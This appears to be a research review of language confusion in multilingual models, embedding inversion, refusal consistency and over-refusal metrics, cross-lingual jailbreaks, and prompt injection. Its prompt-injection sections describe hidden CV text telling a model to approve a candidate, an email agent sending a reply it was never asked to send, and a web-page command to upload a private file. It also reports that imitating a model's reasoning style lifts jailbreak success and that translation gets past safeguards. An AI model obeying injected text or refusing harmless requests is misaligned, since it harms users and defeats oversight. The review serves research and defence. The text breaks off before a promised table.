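Reasoning models sometimes switch languages in the steps they write before answering. This doesn't always count as language confusion, because the user may need only the final answer in a particular language. The switch may even be useful.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mixed languages most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and that they mixed more on harder problems. Some models mix very little. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), at least 92.5% of the sentences in the model s1's reasoning were entirely in English. When s1 mixed languages, it mostly quoted a phrase from the question and then discussed it in English.

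*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traced English–Chinese mixing to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program can confirm that its answer is correct. Models were more accurate on the mathematics problems in MATH500 when they could mix both languages than when the decoder forced them to use one. This result does not establish the paper's conclusion that mixing is a "deliberate strategy". Training that rewards only correct answers could favour useful switches without any strategy, and a decoder that forbids the model's preferred tokens may lower accuracy simply by disrupting its reasoning.

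Training models to mix languages provides better evidence that mixing itself can help. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models on reasoning that kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean and put the rest in English. In most cases these models did better than models trained to reason in only one of the two languages. Reasoning only in Korean lowered accuracy, though less so on questions about Korean culture. A filter that forces a reasoning model to use one language could therefore make its output easier to read but less accurate.

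### Do models confuse languages that resemble each other?

If similarity between languages causes confusion, linguistic typology should help predict which languages a model mixes up. Chen, Li and colleagues tested this with several measures of similarity. One is based on colexification, where a language uses the same word for two meanings. Russian, for example, has one everyday word for both "hand" and "arm". Another is based on whether languages belong to the same family.

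For each language, Chen, Li and colleagues turned its confusion scores with other languages into proportions P, and its similarities to those languages into proportions Q. They compared the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln (P / Q).

The divergence is 0 if the proportions match exactly and grows as they differ. On the benchmark, it averaged 0.149 for one measure of shared word meanings and 12.83 for language families. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that confusion is closely related to shared word meanings and that language family predicts it poorly.

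The value for families is much too large to be taken literally. *URIEL and lang2vec* (Littell, Mortensen and colleagues, 2017) describes the data behind it, in which each language has a list of ones and zeros recording whether it belongs to a given family or branch, such as Indo-European or Germanic. Languages from different families have no ones in common, so their cosine similarity, a standard comparison of two lists, is exactly zero. The published algorithm removes zeros from the confusion scores but leaves those in the similarity data. The divergence would then require division by zero, so the algorithm adds 10⁻¹⁰ to every proportion.

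Suppose that a language's confusion is spread evenly over ten languages. Four belong to its own family and are equally similar to it, while the other six have a similarity of zero. The six zeros contribute

6 × 0.1 × ln (0.1 / 10⁻¹⁰) = 12.43,

and the four related languages contribute −0.37, for a total of 12.07. If the added constant were 10⁻⁵ instead, the total would be 5.16. Nothing about the languages has changed, so most of the result comes from an arbitrary choice in the algorithm.

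The real calculation must also contain values near zero. The divergence is a weighted average of ln (P / Q), so an average of 12.83 requires at least one proportion of confusion to be about 370,000 times the matching proportion of similarity. Related languages don't produce such ratios, but adding 10⁻¹⁰ to a zero easily does. The zeros carry some information, because models do mix languages from different families, but they make it meaningless to compare the size of the divergence with 0.149. Chen and colleagues have published the calculated similarities, so other researchers could repeat the analysis with a method that handles zeros better.

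The low value for shared meanings should also be treated with caution, because it appears to depend heavily on the form of the data. Chen, Li and colleagues obtained 0.149 after converting the meaning data into embeddings, dense lists of numbers that seldom give a similarity of zero. Their other calculation with shared meanings from WordNet, a database of word senses, used yes-or-no entries and gave 1.14. A low divergence can also arise when both sets of proportions are nearly even. The results include no baseline that treats all languages as equally similar, so it is unclear how much the typological data improves on knowing nothing about the languages.

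Software that identifies languages is also more likely to mistake one language for another if they share words. At the word level, some of the link between language similarity and confusion may therefore reflect the software's mistakes rather than the model's.

### Reconstructing text from embeddings

The paper's security evidence comes from embedding inversion, a different task from answering prompts. A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Companies store embeddings in vector databases so that they can search for documents with similar meanings. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) defines embedding inversion as reconstructing a text from its embedding, using queries to the model that produced the embedding. If this works, someone who steals a database of embeddings may be able to read private messages or medical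 notes, even though the database doesn't contain the original text.

The risk is real for some short texts. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested an established method for reconstructing text from embeddings on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the method reconstructed 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, apart from capital letters and spacing. These rates apply only to this method and the chosen datasets, and don't show how often the method would recover a sensitive detail from a longer document.

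Attackers may need little leaked data to reconstruct text from its embeddings. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, measured the overlap between reconstructed and original text on a scale from 0 to 100. With 1,000 leaked examples, the overlap was about 41 for two OpenAI embedding models, compared with 7 for random embeddings. With a single example, it was about 10. But all the reconstruction attacks reviewed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) also needed something besides the embeddings, either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

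Chen, Li and colleagues studied attacks that reconstruct text from its embeddings, across 20 languages. They applied models trained on one or two languages to embeddings of text in the same or other languages. The reconstructed text was often in the wrong language. For example, a model trained on Hindi produced mostly Hindi when the original text was in Hebrew.

They measured success with BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that two texts share. For the languages under attack, the rank correlation between line-level confusion and BLEU was −0.62, so more confusion went with worse reconstruction and, by this measure, hindered the attacker. Part of the correlation may come from pooling attacks on training languages with attacks on other languages, since models that attacked a language they had trained on showed hardly any confusion and often did better. The correlation was −0.48 for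 attacks on languages outside the training data and 0.25, which was not statistically significant, for attacks on training languages.

A low BLEU score doesn't prove that the text stayed private. If a model outputs a private German sentence as an accurate English translation, few words match and the score is close to zero, but the attacker has learned the secret. To detect such leaks, researchers would have to measure whether the output preserves the names, facts and meaning of the original text.

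The correlation also reverses, to +0.66, when the results are grouped by the languages used to train the attack instead of the languages under attack. This doesn't show that confusion helps attackers either, because training on more languages could increase confusion and improve reconstruction without one causing the other. At the final stage of the attack, models trained on one language had an average confusion score of 0.96 and an average BLEU of 6.0, while models trained on two languages averaged 2.9 and 8.6.

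Adding a training language can raise the confusion score even when the output stays the same, because every training language counts as expected. Suppose an attack on German text produces 90% Hindi, 5% German and 5% Urdu. The score is 3.0 if the model trained only on Hindi, but 5.7 if it trained on both Hindi and Urdu. This is because a small share of an expected language raises the score much more than the same share of an unexpected one.

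Similarity between languages helps attackers more clearly than language confusion does. *LAGO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this similarity to improve ALGEN when only a few leaked examples were available in each language. With ten examples, the overlap between the reconstructed and original text rose by 10% to 20%. All seven languages tested were related European ones, and the results were similar whether the method measured similarity by vocabulary or grammar. Some of the gain may therefore come from pooling scarce data across languages, regardless of exactly how similar they are.

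### Is language confusion an "inherent vulnerability"?

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues call language confusion an "inherent vulnerability" of language models, meaning a weakness that arises from a model's design or training and that attackers can exploit. Training clearly does affect how often models use the wrong language. But "inherent" also suggests that the problem is hard to remove, and the benchmark results suggest it isn't. Llama 3.1 passed on 99% of monolingual prompts, compared with 46% for Llama 3, and a modest amount of multilingual data nearly eliminated line-level errors in the Command R experiment. Cross-lingual requests remained harder, but results on them improved too.

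Calling language confusion a security risk requires evidence that it helps an attacker, and the embedding inversion results don't provide it. Some of the least confused languages were also the easiest to reconstruct. At the final stage, Punjabi had a cross-lingual confusion score of 0.80 and a BLEU of 11.5, while Hungarian had 3.38 and 4.6. The attack exploits the information that embeddings retain about a text, and it also works when all the text is in English, so it doesn't require confusion between languages.

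Chen, Li and colleagues also cite jailbreaks that translate a forbidden request into a language with weaker safeguards. These attacks exploit uneven safety training across languages, which is a separate problem from language confusion because the model may well answer in the language the attacker chose.

They suggest that operators could detect attacks by watching for unusually high confusion entropy. They didn't test such a detector, and it would have to distinguish attacks from harmless translations and bilingual conversations. It could also miss replies written entirely in the wrong language, because these can have a confusion entropy of zero.

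## What happens to refusals when the wording changes?

Whether a model refuses a request depends on the wording as well as the intent. A model may refuse a harmful request in one wording and answer it in another, which is why translating a forbidden request can work as a jailbreak. It may also refuse a harmless request because of its wording, for example by declining to explain how to "kill" a frozen program but explaining how to force it to close. Reducing one of these failures can worsen the other, since a stricter safeguard may also refuse more harmless requests.

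### Two models with the same refusal rate

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. They usually measure it with the false rejection rate (FRR), the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. The FRR counts each prompt separately, so it can't show whether a model responds the same way to different wordings of a request. In this constructed example, two models receive five harmless requests in five wordings each. The middle columns show how many wordings of each request each model refuses.

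| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 | FRR | Pairs of wordings with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| Model F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Model F accepts four wordings of each request and refuses one, so 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree. PromptSensiScore is calculated the same way, but with wrong answers instead of refusals. A more consistent model can be worse for the user. Model E refuses every wording of request 1, whereas someone who gets a refusal from model F can probably get an answer by rephrasing.

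### Measuring inconsistent refusal

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, try to measure this inconsistency, which they call "semantic confusion". An earlier version of the paper had the title *When Safety Blocks Sense*. They sampled 2,000 prompts from three public benchmarks and generated five paraphrases of each by swapping words, changing the level of formality, softening or sharpening risky keywords, or rewriting the sentence. A paraphrase had to pass three automatic filters:

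- Its sentence embedding had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with that of the original.
- Its overlap with the original, measured by characters, could be at most 0.90, which excluded trivial edits.
- Its risk score, which combined three moderation tools, had to lie between 0.30 and 0.70.

The resulting dataset, ParaGuard, has 10,724 prompts. The similarity requirement of 0.60 is loose enough that two requests about the same topic can meet it with different intents. The risk filter selects prompts that look borderline, and some of these may be harmful. The paper doesn't report that anyone checked whether the intents match or the prompts are harmless, so some of the refusals it counts as false may be reasonable.

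Each model answered at temperature zero, with every prompt placed inside the same safety instruction. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained an expression such as "sorry" or "cannot". This rule can misclassify a helpful answer that begins with an apology, or a refusal that avoids the usual phrases.

For each refused prompt r, the method finds the five accepted prompts with the most similar sentence embeddings. It compares r with each accepted neighbour a in three ways. The first formula measures how much the tokens differ:

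Drift(a, r) = (1/m) Σ [1 − cos(φ(tᵃ), φ(tʳ))],

where tᵃ and tʳ are a pair of aligned tokens, φ is the model's embedding of a token, and m is the number of tokens in the shorter prompt. The next formula compares how probable the model finds those tokens, given the text before them:

Shift(a, r) = (1/m) Σ |p(tᵃ) − p(tʳ)|.

The last comparison uses perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. For a prompt x with n tokens,

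PPL(x) = exp[−(1/n) Σ ln p(t)].

The perplexity contrast is the absolute difference between PPL(a) and PPL(r), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A weighted sum gives the confusion score of the pair:

CS(a, r) = 0.4 × Drift + 0.1 × Shift + 0.5 × Contrast.

Suppose that a pair has a drift of 0.9, a shift of 0.3 and a contrast of 0.8. Its score is 0.36 + 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.79. The average over the five neighbours is CI(r), the Confusion Index of the refused prompt. Three numbers then describe a model:

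- The Confusion Index (CI) is the average of CI(r) over all refused prompts.
- The Confusion Rate (CR) is the share of refused prompts for which CI(r) is at least 0.75.
- Confusion Depth (CD) is the standard deviation of CI(r).

| Model | Refused prompts | FRR | CI | CR | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 6,670 | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6,342 | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% | 0.029 |
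| Mistral 7B | 499 | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| Mistral Nemo | 517 | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 204 | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% | 0.035 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 500 | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 674 | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 409 | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| o3 | 874 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts, but their Confusion Rates are 40.9% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that the FRR does not capture large differences in consistency. The gap looks so large partly because all nine index averages lie near the cutoff of 0.75, between 0.670 and 0.754. A difference of 0.067 in the index therefore becomes a hundredfold difference in the rate.

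A more serious problem is that the confusion score rises as two prompts become less alike. If a model refused one prompt and accepted an almost identical one, the contradiction would be as clear as possible, yet drift, shift and contrast would all be near zero. A high score means that the refused prompt differs considerably from the accepted ones in its tokens or predictability, which might justify the refusal.

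The neighbours can also come from anywhere in the dataset, including paraphrases of other requests. Model E, which refuses every wording of request 1, would therefore still get a score from comparisons with requests 2 to 5. The paper defines a contradiction as a pair above a minimum similarity, but the published algorithm doesn't apply that minimum. The formulas also need token embeddings and prompt probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't release for its models, and the paper doesn't explain what replaced them.

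The metrics therefore don't show that Qwen 3 refuses more consistently than Mistral. Researchers could get better evidence from ParaGuard by counting how often two paraphrases of one request lead to different decisions, as in the last column of the constructed example.

Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral 7B's refusals are more coherent near risky wording than near safe wording. The Confusion Rate was 27.8% for risky-looking paraphrases, 59.4% for low-risk paraphrases that stayed close to the original text, and 27.3% for low-risk paraphrases that changed more of the wording. Textual overlap therefore fits the pattern better than risk does, but the percentages work out to 5 of 18, 19 of 32 and 3 of 11 refusals, which is too few to support either explanation.

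### Harmful requests that get an answer in another wording

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tests the opposite failure. It gave five models 370 harmful requests in English, each in a standard form and four rewordings with the same meaning. Only six of the 20 comparisons between a rewording and the standard form showed a statistically reliable difference, and in most of those six the rewording made unsafe replies less common.

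For 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, the reply was safe in the standard form but unsafe in at least one other. The averages above can make rewording look harmless or even helpful because gains and losses cancel out, as they can in comparisons of accuracy. No single form exposed all the failures. The share of requests with an unsafe reply in any form was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the share in the worst single form.

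These results are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers ran the standard prompts five times at temperature zero, and none of the 370 requests produced a new unsafe reply. That check doesn't cover the higher temperatures that many applications use. As in Hua and colleagues' template tests, the share of requests that fail in at least one form doesn't measure the chance that a single random rewording will fail.

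### Refusals in other languages

Translating a request changes its wording but not its intent, so a safeguard should treat both versions the same way. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which measures refusal gaps between English and Somali, summarizes the early evidence that safeguards often fail to do this. Yong and colleagues found that translating requests into languages with little training data could get past GPT-4's safeguards, and Deng and colleagues found that models were more likely to give harmful replies in such languages. Both studies date from 2023–24 and tested models from that time.

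Public AI institutes and government offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, North America and Australia have since run a joint test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The test used up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreak attempts. Human annotators judged whether each reply was both safe and relevant.

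On average, 85.1% of replies were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other; the report doesn't identify which model is which. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English but stayed within about 10% to 15% of it. The gap also appeared in languages with plenty of training data, such as Mandarin and Japanese. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% and 14% below the best other language.

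Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time in this category. The test put the system's instructions and the user's text in a single message, which may have made it harder for the models to identify which instructions had priority.

Models can also refuse inconsistently between English and another language without having weaker safeguards in that language overall. The institutes tested Cantonese only on privacy and intellectual property, and found that the English reply was acceptable and the Cantonese one unacceptable about as often as the reverse. Vij and colleagues caution that their results come from single runs, a small pool of annotators and translations of uneven quality.

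Newer models can behave differently. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety. It varied the language between English and Korean. Where a task named particular places or institutions, it also varied the setting between the United States and Korea, which separates the effect of language from that of local context.

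A refusal scored zero. For other replies, the risk score was the weighted share of harmful elements that the reply contained:

r = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if element i is present and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ runs from 1 for generic information to 3 for the most dangerous. If the possible elements had weights of 3, 2 and 1, a reply with only the last would score 1/6. The average over tasks, multiplied by 100, gives the model's score.

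Lee and colleagues found that prompts in Korean consistently produced less harmful output than prompts in English. They had expected Korean settings to weaken the safeguards, and in some models a Korean setting did partly offset this reduction. Most prompts wrapped the request in a jailbreak tactic such as role-play. When the researchers removed these tactics, the advantage of Korean shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. Some of the apparent safety in Korean therefore came from jailbreak tactics working less well in translation.

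*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) is broader, with 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, English prompts drew more harmful replies from some frontier systems than prompts in languages with less training data did. Part of this reversal reflects weaker models' limited ability in those languages. The study considered as possible causes of the safety gap lack of ability, mistranslation and concepts that don't carry over between languages. It found no single cause, and mistranslation correlated only weakly with the gap.

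*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models can represent a request as harmful but still fail to refuse it. The models it tested refused fewer harmful requests in languages with less training data, while they continued to answer harmless ones. Their internal activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in these languages, but the signal was weaker. These results fit the paper's argument, but information that researchers can read from a model's activations doesn't necessarily influence the model's decision.

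Over-refusal can also vary between languages, although it was very rare on the medical questions in *HealMed* (2026). GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash none. The test counted only explicit refusals that gave no useful information, which is stricter than searching for keywords such as "sorry". Vij and colleagues found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, so keyword searches may work especially badly across languages.

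The 2025–26 evidence no longer supports the general claim that switching to a language with less training data weakens every model's safeguards, but it does not show that the problem is solved. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. Tests of the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, are mostly in English. It is also unclear whether failures in other languages come from the model or from the filters around it, so the brief recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

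### Does a recorded jailbreak mean real harm?

A reply that counts as a successful jailbreak may be useless to a criminal. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) argues that many recorded jailbreaks are hallucinations, and proposes checking whether the content is accurate and would work. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends the objection to the language models that judge the replies. If the jailbroken model and the judge both lack accurate information about the subject, the judge may classify invented instructions as dangerous. "Confusion" in this title means a model's inability to tell real harmful knowledge from false detail, not inconsistent refusal or language confusion.

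To measure models' knowledge without jailbreaks, Yan and colleagues used professional manuals and underground sources to write questions about drugs, explosives and firearms, and financial fraud. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models on these questions, with and without asking for reasoning.

| Type of question | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Share of expected keywords in the answer | 17–28% |
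| Multiple choice | Correct in all three orders of the options | 41–62% |
| True or false | Correct judgment | 62–67% |

The models had some knowledge, since guessing would get only about 1.6% of the multiple-choice questions right in all three orders. But their knowledge was patchy, whereas jailbreaks had induced GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B to respond to nearly every request on a standard list. The keyword score may understate what the models know, because the scoring is rigid and a model that declines to answer would also score badly.

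The models answered 82% to 84% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in at least one of the three orders. Yan and colleagues see this as a sign of further hidden knowledge, but guessing could explain most of it. A model that knew 55% of the answers and guessed the rest independently each time would be right in all three orders about 56% of the time and in at least one about 81%.

The models did well at planning harmless tasks structured like harmful ones, scoring 0.84 to 0.86 out of 1 for completeness and 0.70 to 0.72 for coherence. So a model might still help a user who already has the missing facts. Knowledge also varies between models. In a wider multiple-choice test, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct in every order on 67% to 70% of the questions, depending on the subject. Results from 2025 can't show that newer models lack dangerous knowledge.

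Yan and colleagues tested automated judges using 50 harmful questions and answers based on real knowledge. They gradually replaced the facts in the answers with false information but kept the malicious tone. When all the facts had been replaced, the judges still labelled most answers as successful jailbreaks. The false positive rate averaged 76% across five judging methods and four models. One method flagged 98% to 100% of these answers with every model. The most selective method ranged from 0% to 60%, but a judge that also misses real harm can reach 0%.

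When a model tries to help with a crime but gives wrong instructions, labeling the attack a success is correct if the label means that the safeguard failed, but not if it means that the reply would help a criminal. An attack success rate based on such labels can therefore be a fair measure of how often safeguards fail and still greatly overstate the danger.

Judges can record too many jailbreaks when replies contain toxic language without substance, but they can also record too few when harmful replies include a polite disclaimer. In the joint test by public institutes, the automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common reason was that a reply opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge often accepted such replies.

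More specific scoring could reduce both errors. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies in *GuidedBench* and concluded that a lack of criteria tailored to each harmful request had led to misleading claims about how well attacks work. For the most serious risks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other resources. Counting refusals can't replace this measurement, which requires experts in the subject and a comparison with people who don't have the model.

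## When do models mistake data for instructions?

People often give a model text that someone else wrote, such as an email to summarize or a web page to search for a price. That text may inform the answer, but it should not change the task. If an email says a meeting has moved to Tuesday, the summary should include that, but if the email also asks its reader to delete last week's messages, the model should not delete anything.

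To test whether a model mistakes data for instructions, a researcher has to check whether it did something the user didn't ask for. Comparing outputs can reveal failures when a change preserves the input's meaning, but adding a sentence to a document changes its content, so a different summary may be correct.

A model can mistake data for instructions even without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi et al., 2024) describes a simulated email client that used Microsoft's Phi-3-medium. The user asked only for a summary, and the model had been instructed never to act on requests in the emails. One email, about a team-building event, included a request for the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent it.

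### From a job application to a decision

In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the same weakness. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a system that helps recruiters. The system puts its instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements in the same prompt as the text of the CV. One candidate has added hidden text to their CV telling the model to approve the application.

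A recruiter who opens the CV doesn't see the hidden instruction, but the model receives it with the rest of the text. If the model follows the instruction, it approves the candidate, and the system treats that approval as an assessment of the candidate's experience. This wastes a few minutes if a recruiter reads every approved CV, but if the system sends out invitations automatically, the candidate has in effect made the decision. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and describe it as indirect because the candidate never had direct access to the system.

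### SQL injection and the confused deputy

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately. The command is complete before the text arrives, so the database can only store the text or compare it with other values, even if the text contains SQL.

David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar fix. A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the instruction and the data, such as a CV, as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of it.

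David C compares the language model to a confused deputy. A classic example is a printing service that can read every file on a computer. A user who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, and the service does. The programmer can fix this by making the service check the user's permissions first, which works because the service can identify who made the request. When an AI assistant tries to forward a file, however, its output doesn't reliably show whether the request came from the owner of the mailbox or from a stranger's email. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what the system around the model can do.

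### Does a missing boundary make the problem permanent?

The post says in one passage that it is "very possible" that developers may never totally mitigate prompt injection in the way they can mitigate SQL injection, and in another that the risk "can't be mitigated". The first, weaker claim is easier to defend.

Language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so nothing guarantees that a model will separate them, but it could still learn to. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, and the probability of the next token can depend on those marks as it does on any other tokens. A model that predicts tokens could therefore ignore every command inside a document, though this doesn't show that training can make it do so reliably.

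Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case". A commenter objected that the paper behind this claim is about jailbreaks, and that other architectures might keep trusted and untrusted tokens apart. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture meant to do this.

Changing the architecture may not stop models from mistaking data for instructions. A database can store a name without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret a document to summarize it. Users also often want a model to act on what a document says, such as by following a recipe or fixing the faults listed in a bug report. Whether a sentence counts as data or as an instruction then depends on what the user meant. Even if a model ignored every command it wasn't meant to follow, false claims could still mislead it. For example,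 a CV that falsely claims ten years of experience can win approval without giving the model any instruction.

A guarantee like the one parameterized queries provide therefore seems unlikely for a general-purpose assistant. But researchers can infer little from this about how often models fail, so they have to measure it.

### A score for separating instructions from data

Zverev and colleagues treat a model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Let s be a task, d a document, and x a short extra request that has nothing to do with the task. The separation score is

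sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))],

where E is the average over many examples and D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ. In the first output the extra request is part of the data, and in the second it is part of the instructions. A model that simply joins its two inputs together can't tell these cases apart, so it scores 0.

There are too many possible outputs to calculate this directly, so the practical version looks for a telltale word. In one example, the task is to say whether a text about a failed product launch is positive, negative or neutral. The extra request asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" would hardly ever appear in an answer to the original task, so its presence shows that the model answered the question about crows. Let A be the number of examples in which the word appears when the request is in the instructions, B the number of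 those in which it does not appear when the request is in the data, and n the number of all examples. Then

separation = B / A and utility = A / n.

Suppose a model answers the extra request in 80 of 100 examples when the request is in the instructions. If it also answers in 60 of those 80 when the request is in the data, its separation is 20/80, or 25%, and its utility is 80%.

The test had 9,160 examples and covered nine models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows some of the results, with separation first and utility second.

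| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt that marks the data | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8%, 83.3% | 95.3%, 96.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6%, 79.2% | 89.5%, 83.2% | Not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2%, 36.7% | 92.4%, 15.3% | 95.0%, 30.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8%, 86.0% | 49.8%, 74.0% | 98.4%, 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3%, 83.3% | 62.6%, 59.7% | 93.3%, 16.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3%, 84.8% | 30.8%, 86.2% | 97.0%, 69.2% |

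The scores for plain prompts overstate the problem, because most of the models received the data as an ordinary user message, and developers train chat models to answer questions in user messages. When the prompt marked the data and told GPT-4 not to follow instructions in it, GPT-4's separation score rose to 95.3%. GPT-4 had also helped to write the test, which may have given it an advantage. Even so, it answered the question in the data in the remaining 4.7% of examples, or about 416.

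Training raised separation in every open model, but average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Llama 2 mostly stopped answering the extra request even when it was in the instructions. It may have learned to ignore odd second requests wherever they appear, rather than to tell instructions from data. The separation score doesn't measure this, because it counts only the examples in which the model answered the request in the instructions. Zverev and colleagues also note that experiments like theirs can't prove that existing techniques are unable to solve the problem.

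### How models infer who is speaking

Developers now usually mark text with role tags, which show whether it comes from the system's developer, the user, the model itself or a tool such as a web browser. A model might resist a command injected into a web page because the tag shows that the text came from a tool, or because the command resembles attacks it saw during training. Only the first kind of resistance should work against unfamiliar attacks.

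In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that four open models identified the source of a text more by its style than by its tag. They put the same passages of web text inside five different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's hidden states. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to real conversations. When they put a user's words inside a tool tag, the classifier still gave those words an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, and at most 20% of being tool output.

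The further a token was from the start of the prompt, the less its hidden state resembled that of a system instruction, and adding system tags didn't prevent this. This may be why models treat long system prompts as less authoritative.

The hidden states also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 trials, an AI agent (a model that can take actions with tools) had to summarize a web page containing a command to upload a private file. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's hidden states least resembled user text, and 70% of the time when they most resembled it.

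That is a correlation, but another experiment provides causal evidence. Ye and colleagues added text that imitated the model's own reasoning to harmful requests, and the attacks succeeded 61% of the time. When they made the same arguments in a different style, the rate fell to 10%.

The researchers conclude that models resist injections by memorizing attack patterns, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Ordinary injections succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against all but one of the models in their file-upload test. Those models may have resisted because the attack was familiar, or because uploading a file has nothing to do with summarizing a web page. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The classifier results also come only from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

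Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment that fits the memorization account. Researchers used two automated tools to find attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small model, then retrained one copy of it on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on 4,282 from the other. They tested both copies on 40 tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The most effective attack hijacked the first copy on 19 tasks and the second, which had trained on fewer attacks, on only 11.

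The researchers suspect that the larger collection was mostly rewordings of a few tricks. The test had only 40 tasks, so chance could explain some of the difference, but the larger collection also gave worse protection in three of the four setups they tried.

### How often do attacks succeed in 2026?

In July 2026 Anthropic published the success rates of attacks on its Claude Opus 5 model and several other models in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. One test used 1,130 known attacks in 28 scenarios involving harm such as data theft, deleted files and unwanted payments. The security company Gray Swan, public AI institutes from the UK and the US, and several developers helped build the test.

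An attacker who made 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The chance was 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the chance was 0.2% against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

If attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol were independent, a 3.1% chance of success per attempt would give an attacker a 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%, chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The actual figure is about half that, which suggests that successes cluster in certain scenarios. The comparison should be read with caution because Anthropic ran it. However, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while its competitors' public services may have included some.

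A fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how well a model resists an attacker who adapts, so Anthropic also used attackers that refined their methods. For models that reasoned before acting, the table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

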